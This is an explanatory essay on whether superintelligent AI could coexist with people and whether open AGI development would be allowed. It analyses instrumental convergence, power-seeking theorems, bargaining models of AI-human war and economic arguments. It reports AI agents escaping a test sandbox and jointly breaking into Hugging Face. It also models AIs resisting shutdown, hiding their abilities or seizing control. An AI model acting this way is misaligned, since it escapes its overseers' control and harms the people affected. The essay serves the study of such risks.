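# Could superintelligent AI coexist with humanity, and would humanity permit AGI to be developed openly?

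## What do the two questions ask?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. A superintelligence, which some writers call a hyper-intelligent AI, is far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Several large companies are trying to build AGI and expect superintelligence to follow. The first question is whether humanity could live alongside a superintelligence over the long run. The second is whether governments and publics would let anyone develop AGI in the open, or would suppress it or confine it to laboratories and military programmes for fear that its goals would clash with those of democratic societies. The two questions can have different answers, but they are linked because a government that expects coexistence to fail has a reason to forbid open development.

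The worry is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, and so on. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave the subject its present vocabulary and made meeting that condition its main problem.

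### Terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model using an automatic process that adjusts the weights until the model does well on huge quantities of text and on practice tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. At the start of December 2026, the term applies to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all released in November.

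Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match those of the people it affects. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably tends to bring about, whether or not the system experiences wanting it.

Researchers set the bar for AGI at different heights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, put it at the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is lower than the skilled worker in the definition above. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, require most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wording can change forecasts greatly. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both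 dates may well be too late (prediction markets now centre on the 2030s), but they are 69 years apart for what sounds like the same event. A government that wanted to forbid AGI would meet the same difficulty, because its law would need a test for what counts as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives the term's lack of empirical grounding as one reason why policymakers struggle to write effective rules.

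Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. They also note that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies that share what they learn. Living with it would then be more like living with another civilisation than with a clever individual. Physical and computational limits apply to any intelligence, however, so it is a mistake for an argument to assume that a superintelligence would be all-powerful.

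### What AI can do in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

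Other results from the same year concern software and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. On 26 November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. By his account the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, but other mathematicians can at least test a proof written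 in Lean.

None of this amounts to AGI on the definition used here. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models already exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough, and the same issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. These abilities, together with the growth in computation behind them, make the two questions practical. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25), or by a factor of ten billion if the trend lasted a decade. Whether ability would grow at the same rate is unknown. Each further gain might need exponentially more computation, which would make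 progress slow.

### Three standards of coexistence

Coexistence means people and a superintelligent AI existing together over the long run. By itself the word promises little, since cattle coexist with farmers. At least three standards are in use:

- Survival: humanity does not die out.
- No loss: people are no worse off than they were before AI.
- Control: people keep control of their future, which includes the power to change the AI or switch it off.

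Suppose a superintelligence runs a country's power grid, hospitals and food supply, and runs them well. Nobody goes hungry, and people live longer than their grandparents did. After thirty years, the people vote in a referendum to run the grid themselves, even if that means some blackouts. The system calculates that the change would cause deaths, so it keeps running the grid, and nobody can make it stop. These people have survived, and by most measures they are better off than before AI, but they have lost control of their future.

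Control does not guarantee survival either, since a society in full control of its AI could use it to fight a war that nobody survives. So evidence that an outcome would meet one standard is not enough to show that it would meet another.

Both of the more demanding standards need to be more specific. "No worse off" could apply to the average person or to every person, and the average can rise while millions of people become worse off. "People keep control" doesn't specify which people, so it could describe a dictator who commands an obedient superintelligence while his subjects have no control. Here it means that people at large keep control through institutions they can change.

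Alignment would not settle who is in control, since an AI that shared people's goals might still make the decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 with a call for limits on superintelligence, adopts the control standard outright. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes a wider dispute over such a "handover". Many participants oppose giving the future to AI, and many also concede that strong forces would push towards doing so once a superintelligence existed. A benevolent handover could be acceptable to someone who asks only for survival and no loss, but not to someone who asks for control.

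### Four senses of open development

Open development is development that outsiders can see and take part in. The term covers four things, and a government can forbid one of them while allowing most or all of the rest.

| Sense | What it means | What could go on if a government forbade only this |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful private development | Companies and individuals may build the system | A state laboratory could build it, publish its methods and offer the public a service |
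| Public access | Anyone may use the finished model, usually over the internet | Companies could build models for approved users and publish their research |
| Published research | Developers explain how they built the system | Companies could sell the use of models whose design they keep secret |
| Open weights | Anyone may download the weights, then run and alter the model | Companies could sell the use of models that stay on their own computers |

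The leading companies already mix these. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November, and none has open weights. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to the public. It reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, mainly for organisations that pass its checks. Giving a finished model only to approved users is called restricted release. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber in the same way, while the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model, as PYMNTS reported.

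The four senses are partly linked. Releasing a model's weights also gives the public access, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, so a ban on public access would have to cover open weights too. Open weights don't require published research, since a developer can release the weights and keep its training method secret. Open weights are also by far the hardest to withdraw, because a company can quickly end access to its own service but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

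Anyone who predicts that "open AGI will never be allowed" therefore has to say what they mean by "open". A country could allow public access to an AGI but forbid open weights, so that any adult could use it but nobody could download it.

### The sceptic's argument

Sceptics who expect governments to keep AGI out of public hands seldom state every step of their reasoning. The argument below is a reconstruction, and any one writer may accept only part of it.

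1. A superintelligent AI could have goals that conflict with what democratic publics choose.
2. Governments will recognise this, or will want the AI's military power for themselves.
3. Governments are able to confine it.
4. So governments will suppress AGI, or keep it in military and laboratory settings.

Premise 1 is the easiest to defend because it claims only a possibility. Its defender would have to show that training can produce a system with goals its makers did not intend. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) partly support this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they write that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals so as to avoid unwanted behaviour. But the premise is about publics, and an AI could obey its owner fully while working against everyone else. The defender would also need to explain how to tell what a divided public has chosen. In *Governance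 of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

Premise 2 combines two motives that lead to different policies. Fear of an AI's goals is a reason to have no AGI at all, whereas a desire for military power is a reason to build one and deny it to others. Laws and orders that cite loss of control would be evidence of the fear, while defence budgets, contracts and secret programmes would be evidence of the desire. In its November statement, OpenAI says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security. That is plausible, but it is a company's view of what governments want, not a government commitment. The sceptic must also show that either motive would outweigh the reasons for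 openness, such as tax revenue, new medicines and voters who use these systems every day.

The military motive does not depend on premise 1, since a government might seize a perfectly aligned AGI because it was useful. Even the fear depends only on the belief that an AI's goals could conflict with the public's, whether or not that belief is correct. The answer to the coexistence question, however, depends on whether the premise is true.

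Confinement, in premise 3, covers two tasks. The first is to keep the technology from rival companies, thieves and foreign states. The sceptic would have to show that governments can control the necessary chips, protect the weights from theft and get every other capable country to cooperate, since a single refusal could undo the policy. The second task is to keep the AI itself from escaping. The Hugging Face break-in is a bad sign for that, because the agents began in an environment meant to isolate them and were well short of superintelligence.

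Premises 1 and 3 are in tension. The more capable the AI, the more its goals matter and the harder it is to confine. The argument is strongest if governments act early, when AGI is close and superintelligence is not, but the danger is also hardest to demonstrate to a legislature then.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if governments choose to use their power and keep using it. Testing the conclusion requires specifying a time period and what "open" means. A two-year delay in public access would not establish it, nor would a permanent ban on open weights if everyone could still use AGI through a company's website.

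## Why might a superintelligent AI come into conflict with people?

Different goals do not have to lead to a fight. A stamp collector and a birdwatcher can live on the same street for decades. Anyone who fears a superintelligence with its own goals therefore has to explain why it would get in people's way, and why the two sides would then fight instead of settling. The usual explanation for the first is a claim called instrumental convergence, and the explanation for the second comes mostly from the study of war.

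### Instrumental convergence

Suppose a city gives an AI the goal of keeping its trains on time, and the AI chooses each action by its expected effect on punctuality over the coming decades. If the city switches the AI off, more trains will run late, so staying on serves the goal. If engineers rewrite the goal to favour low fares, punctuality will suffer, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. More computing power would improve its forecasts, and more money would let it buy spare trains. The same reasoning would apply to an AI whose goal was to cure cancer or make paperclips.

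An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will have the same instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the idea in 2008 in "The Basic AI Drives". Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012, arguing that some things raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. His list includes preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. Pursuing these goals could bring an AI into conflict with people, because people control the off switch and need many of the same resources to live.

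In this account, an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them, but only if it had a long-term goal that more resources would keep helping it achieve. An AI that aimed only to run today's trains on time would have little reason to buy a power station. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof that Mowshowitz reported in November did not require resources on that scale. An agent's incentive to acquire resources depends on how much additional resources would help it and what it risks by taking them.

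### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of this argument mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states and actions that move an agent between them with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later reward, so an agent with γ near 1 is very patient.

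They define the power of a state *s* as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

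The proof that optimal agents tend to keep their options open works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a choice of two. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. In four of them the 3 is on the right, so going right is best in two-thirds of cases. If the state on the left is "switched off" and the right path leads to a choice of a thousand final states, shutdown is best in only one case out of 1,001.

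The general theorem is weaker than the result in that toy example. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score, make it optimal to avoid being eaten immediately, because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes.

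None of this shows that a trained AI will seek power. The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues point out that training rarely produces one in a complicated environment, even when the trained AI outperforms every human. The theorem also counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas developers choose their rewards. A developer who rewards an AI for stopping when told is deliberately choosing from the minority that do not favour seeking power. "Power" here means having options, and the paper does not establish when an agent that keeps its own options open will take away other agents' options. Optimal policies also do not always tend to seek power. In one of the paper's examples, the route with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions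 to extend to more realistic settings, but they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has taken this criticism furthest. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he extends the criticism to the instrumental convergence thesis itself. He argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one.

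It is much easier to show that power would help with most goals than to show that an AI would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money helps with most human goals too, yet few people rob banks, partly because robbers usually get caught. A defender of the power-seeking argument can fairly reply that the police are stronger than any robber, while a superintelligence might face nobody stronger than itself. But then the danger depends on the balance of strength as well as on the AI's goals. The reply also leaves open what goals training actually produces, which no theorem about optimal policies can settle.

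### The sunlight argument

Some optimists accept that a superintelligence would want resources but argue that the solar system has so many that the AI could leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which MIRI republished.

Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap and give up the sunlight that falls on Earth, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. That fraction is the area of Earth's disc (radius 6.4 million metres) divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance (150 billion metres), which works out to (6.4 million ÷ 300 billion)². Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and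 the same fraction of his fortune is $77. He could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it, and the superintelligence would likewise need a reason to leave the gap.

People might not be able to earn enough through trade to pay for the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns need 76 hours of work in total without trade and 70 with it, even though one country is faster at making both. But the law assumes that both parties continue to exist, and it doesn't show that people could do more with Earth's sunlight than the AI could. For example, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

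The argument also depends on the AI continuing to seek more power after it has a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect this is commercial. If a company built an AI that withdrew to the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also compares AI with Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about pawns but fights for every one because that is part of searching for a win. Even an AI that used few resources might build a successor that used more, since that could be the easiest way to reach its goal. The commercial reason is the most convincing. It doesn't show that every superintelligence would keep seeking more resources, but one that did would be enough to cause a conflict.

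Yudkowsky successfully rebuts the claim that the size of the solar system makes people safe. But his arithmetic also supports a case for optimism. If an AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, it might do so even if it cared about people only slightly. MIRI's essay accepts that caring would be enough, and adds that an AI that did care would hardly need a large solar system to spare people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Slight concern might also turn out badly. An AI could value people as specimens and keep a few thousand of them, which would meet the survival standard but neither of the others.

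Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a fuller case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Training rewards certain behaviour, but the drives that produce this behaviour may have little to do with what the developers wanted. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. In the same way, an AI that learned to please its users might pursue something that pleases them only under training conditions. Very few of the futures that best satisfied such a preference would include healthy, free people. The book also argues that a superintelligence would win any conflict, so Yudkowsky and Soares want all countries to stop trying to build one.

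They don't oppose superintelligence forever. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a critical review of the book, quotes a footnote in which they hope that Earth's descendants, including superhuman AI, will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder". Their comparison with evolution is the part of their case most open to dispute. Developers can question an AI and retrain it when they see a problem, which natural selection could not do with its products, though a sufficiently capable AI might learn to give the answers developers want.

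### Why not strike a bargain?

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. They could avoid this damage by agreeing in advance on roughly the split that a war would produce. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states fight anyway mainly because of private information and commitment problems. Goldstein applies both explanations to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025).

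Suppose A and B are dividing a stake worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the stake. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Any deal that gives A a share between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) is at least as good as war for both. (Goldstein mistakenly gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's value for war.) The range of acceptable deals is *d* wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room to settle. With even odds and a fifth of the stake destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and both do better with any split between 40:60 and 60:40.

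Private information can eliminate that range. Keep *d* at 0.2, but suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while people put their own at 0.7. The AI will accept no less than 0.64 and people no less than 0.56. These add up to 1.2, so no split satisfies both. The two sides can't simply tell each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and some strengths disappear once revealed. For example, an AI that proved it could break into a power grid would also show the grid's owners what to repair.

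Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe between people and AI. Nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. People may also be overconfident. A government that thinks of AI as a mere tool might be certain it would win and see no reason to negotiate.

Commitment problems are harder to solve because they can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Suppose people would win a conflict with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 later, because the AI is improving. There is one period now and ten later, and a war now settles the division of the stake for all eleven. Fighting takes 0.1 of the stake from each side in every period. People would therefore get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period by fighting now. If they wait, the AI could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period by fighting later,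 so it would leave them at most 0.2.

| What happens | People's share now | People's share in each of ten later periods | People's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fight now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Peace, with the best offer the AI would honour | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Peace, with an enforceable promise of half | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

People would strike first, even if the AI offered them the whole stake today. An enforceable promise by the AI to settle for 0.5 per period later would suit both sides, and would give the AI 5 in total, against 3.3 from a war now (11 × 0.3). But once the AI is stronger, it can get 0.8 per period by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the promise, and people know this in advance.

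If people's later chance of winning fell only to 0.35, peace could match the value of war (1 + 10 × 0.45 = 5.5), and a smaller fall would make a bargain possible. This supports Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities. If people's chance of winning now were below about 0.37, fighting would be worth less than 3 to them and they would accept the poor peace. People are therefore most likely to strike first while they still expect to win. An AI that understood this might attack first, or hide its abilities until that danger had passed.

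Goldstein gives several reasons to expect sudden shifts in power, including AI that improves its own successors. He adds that the obvious terms of a settlement would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker as soon as it agreed, and people who let an AI improve itself would soon face a stronger one. A war would not necessarily stay limited, either. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in human cities.

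Rival governments can face the same problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially commitment problems, raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

These models describe parties of roughly comparable strength. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with human-level power, and says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills. A commenter on the LessWrong introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* similarly argued that learning to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem. Bargaining theory is therefore most useful for understanding the years when AI is catching up with people. If AI later became overwhelmingly stronger, people's survival would depend much more on whether it cared about them or had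 some use for them.

### When would an AI choose to fight?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint from January, puts the AI's side of the decision into a formula. The AI earns a reward *r* at every step. If it cooperates, people may switch it off at each step with probability *q*, after which it earns nothing. If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost *C* and nobody can ever switch it off. With discount factor γ, the two choices are worth:

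- Cooperation: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *q*))
- Takeover: −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ)

If a patient AI, with γ = 0.99 and *r* = 1, faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 to it and takeover is worth 99 − *C*. The AI gains by taking over if the cost, *C*, is below 48.75, which is nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. An impatient AI with γ = 0.5 would not take over even at no cost and with a 50% chance of shutdown at each step, because it hardly values the future reward that takeover would protect.

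Saklakov then adds a human authority that understands these incentives. He argues that peace requires the AI to expect that fighting would leave it worse off. If it would gain or break even, people have a reason to shut it down first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to hold back. He also warns that checking whether a real system meets this condition may be computationally infeasible, which would leave people guessing.

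The condition is sensible, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover could fail, and failure meant permanent shutdown, the patient AI would gain from an attempt only if its chance of success were better than about 51% (50.25 ÷ 99), even if the attempt had no other downside. A cautious AI with poor odds would cooperate, at least until its odds improved.

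Saklakov also treats the chance of shutdown as fixed, though people could change it. If they could credibly promise never to switch the AI off, cooperation would be worth 100 to the AI and takeover at most 99, so it would cooperate. In this model, people can secure peace by giving up the off switch, but that means giving up the control standard of coexistence. The model also has only one AI and one human authority, so it leaves out rival governments and rival AIs that might restrain one another.

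Two of the paper's broader claims need correcting. Saklakov writes that "almost all" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown and credits this to Turner and colleagues, but they prove it only for "most" reward functions, which in their sense can mean little more than half. His result that an aligned AI never fights is built into his model, which represents alignment as an enormous penalty for fighting, and it doesn't show how anyone could build such an AI.

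### Bees, squirrels and indifference

Critics of this line of argument often use biology to argue that powerful species rarely try to exterminate weaker ones. People could wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. They mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. If bees had worried about the rise of humanity 12,000 years ago, they would have overestimated the danger. On this view, a more capable AI would be better at destroying people but also better at cooperating with them or keeping out of their way, so greater ability alone does not make catastrophe more likely.

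That last point is a good objection to moving directly from "could" to "would". But the examples are a weak guide to probabilities. Bees are safe partly because pollination is hard to replace, and a superintelligence might be able to replace anything people do for it. Human indifference has harmed the animals of cleared rainforests much more than it has harmed plankton. A count of living species also leaves out those that people have already driven extinct. Even a happy outcome on this model could resemble domestication, in which people are well fed but have no say.

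Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher whose exchange with Wei Dai on LessWrong partly inspired Goldstein's paper, made a related objection in 2024: an AI that does not need people also has little reason to harm them. This usefully corrects stories about malicious AI. War consumes resources, and an AI with nothing to gain from people's deaths would have no motive to start one. But the objection holds only while people are neither in the way nor a threat. They occupy land and use energy, and they might switch the AI off or build a rival to it. In the sunlight argument, an AI with nothing against people harms them by putting the energy to another use.

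Bengio and colleagues offer a less comforting comparison from biology, with invasive species. Grey squirrels from North America replaced red squirrels across most of England without hunting them, by competing for the same food and carrying a virus that killed the reds. Bees and people have lived alongside each other for thousands of years, but a superintelligence would be new, and nothing in human society would have adapted to it. The comparison is also limited, because people decide how to train an AI and whether to release it, while red squirrels had no such choice about the greys.

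## Could trade, mutual need or law protect people if the AI did not care about them?

Some economists and lawyers think a superintelligence that did not care about people might still cooperate with them, as shopkeepers serve customers they do not care about in return for payment. The AI would have to want something that people could supply, or lose more by breaking the law than by keeping it. If either condition could be relied on, people's safety would depend much less on giving the AI the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do.

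### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, thinks most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than people at everything. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle behind Yudkowsky's hot dogs and buns. Using an AI for one job gives up the value of the best other job it could have done. In Smith's example, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

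The argument can still hold as AI becomes more abundant. A richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do, so the cost of diverting it to routine work keeps rising. But the argument requires a limit on the supply of AI that does not apply equally to people. A shortage of computing power would qualify, since people do not run on chips, but a shortage of energy would not, since people need it too. If anyone could supply the same hour of computing power for $50 of energy, the fifth of it needed to do the human doctor's work would cost $10, so nobody would pay her more than that.

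Smith makes an exception for this case. If energy were the only limit on producing more AI, the owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He thinks this unlikely, partly because chip factories also limit production (the cost of building one doubles about every four years) and partly because governments would probably restrict AI's energy use before they let people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some legal restriction on data centres.

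Even without the exception, the principle protects people less than it seems to. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on LessWrong, points out that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs there are or what they pay. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this could end. An AI that kept its own earnings would pay people only for what it wanted from them.

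### Law and property

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what future robots want than about whether both sides accept the same law. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he argued, a shared law lets each side get what it wants through trade and settle disputes without violence. Once people have few useful skills to sell, he compares them to retirees choosing a country to live in, who mostly need the locals to respect their property. He expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world, in a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*.

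This proposal requires people to have property, but not useful work. It depends on the AIs using the same law among themselves, so that robbing people would unsettle a system the AIs also relied on. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, starts from the idea that taking someone's property seems worthwhile if its value to the thief, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of what the owner would produce with it. If a field is worth 100 to an AI and its owner's crops are worth 60, theft is worthwhile whenever it costs less than 40. A shared law protects people by raising that cost. But AIs could also keep a law that protected only AIs, just as slave-owning societies had elaborate property law that did not protect slaves.

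In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights early. They consider human-level AIs whose goals people do not share. An AI that cannot own anything has little to gain from honest trade and little to lose from violence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Many small trades over a long period would then be worth more to both sides than a war.

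The proposal could help with AIs that still want human goods and services. It excludes the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni, 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*). The excluded AIs include the superintelligence people most need protection from.

### What would a selfish superintelligence take?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson argues that even an AI too strong for any government to control could have selfish reasons for restraint. He imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which people own. If governments can still punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's advantages from the scenario one at a time.

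Suppose governments can no longer punish the AI, but several superintelligences each control a territory and people can move some of their zinc production between them. The local AI can take everything, or take a moderate amount and leave people enough that they stay. If taking everything yields 10 now and 2 in each later period, because people leave, while moderate taking yields 6 in every period, then restraint gives the AI 4 less now and 4 more in each later period. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the AI's discount factor is at least 0.5. In general, the discount factor must be at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*), where *S* is the yield from taking everything now, *T* is the yield in each period from restraint, and *s* is the yield in each period after the AI takes everything.

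This "market for theft" works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. People who flee also cannot take their land or mines with them.

If the AIs collude, or one of them dominates, people are trapped. Thompson argues that, by the same formula, the AI would still do better by taxing people than by ruining them, because people who lose everything stop producing. He calls such an AI a rational autocrat. He expects it to be patient, since software with backups has no natural lifespan, and warns that designing AIs to be short-sighted could backfire. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, an impatient AI would not bother to take over. The models differ because the gains from Saklakov's takeover come only later, while the gains from Thompson's theft are immediate.

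In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson borrows his answer from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance for goods people have not yet made. If trade is worth 6 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, it pays in advance as long as it values a payoff in the next period at least half as much as the same payoff now. Thompson says people's welfare worsens from case to case, but his payoffs give them the full benefit of trade in this case, which is more than they keep under the autocrat.

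The threat works only if people hold out together and the AI cannot force them to work. Thompson considers slavery separately and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output. That might satisfy the survival standard, but these people would have no control over their future, and the model does not show that they would be as well off as they were before AI.

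Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is right within his model, but in every case he models, the AI wants something that people produce.

### A model of mutual need

Mohseni asks what happens as that need disappears. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials.

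| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | People's share of the resources |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, higher with it) |
| κ | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labour and institutions working |
| xₕ | The share that leaves people as well off as before AI |
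| α | Alignment: the weight that the AI gives to people's payoff |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, between 0 and 1 |
| δ | Cost of conflict to people: the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that they lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | Cost of conflict to the AI, as a fraction of the most it could produce (not a discount factor here) |

The payoffs are:

- People: *u*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*sx*)
- The AI's goal output: *G*(*x*) = κ(1 − *x*) if people get at least x̄, and θκ(1 − *x*) if they get less
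- The AI overall: (1 − α)*G*(*x*) + α*u*(*x*)

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63, which Mohseni calls their baseline. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands (*s* = 10), people need only a tenth of the resources to reach that baseline. In this model, the share they need, xₕ, is 1/*s*.

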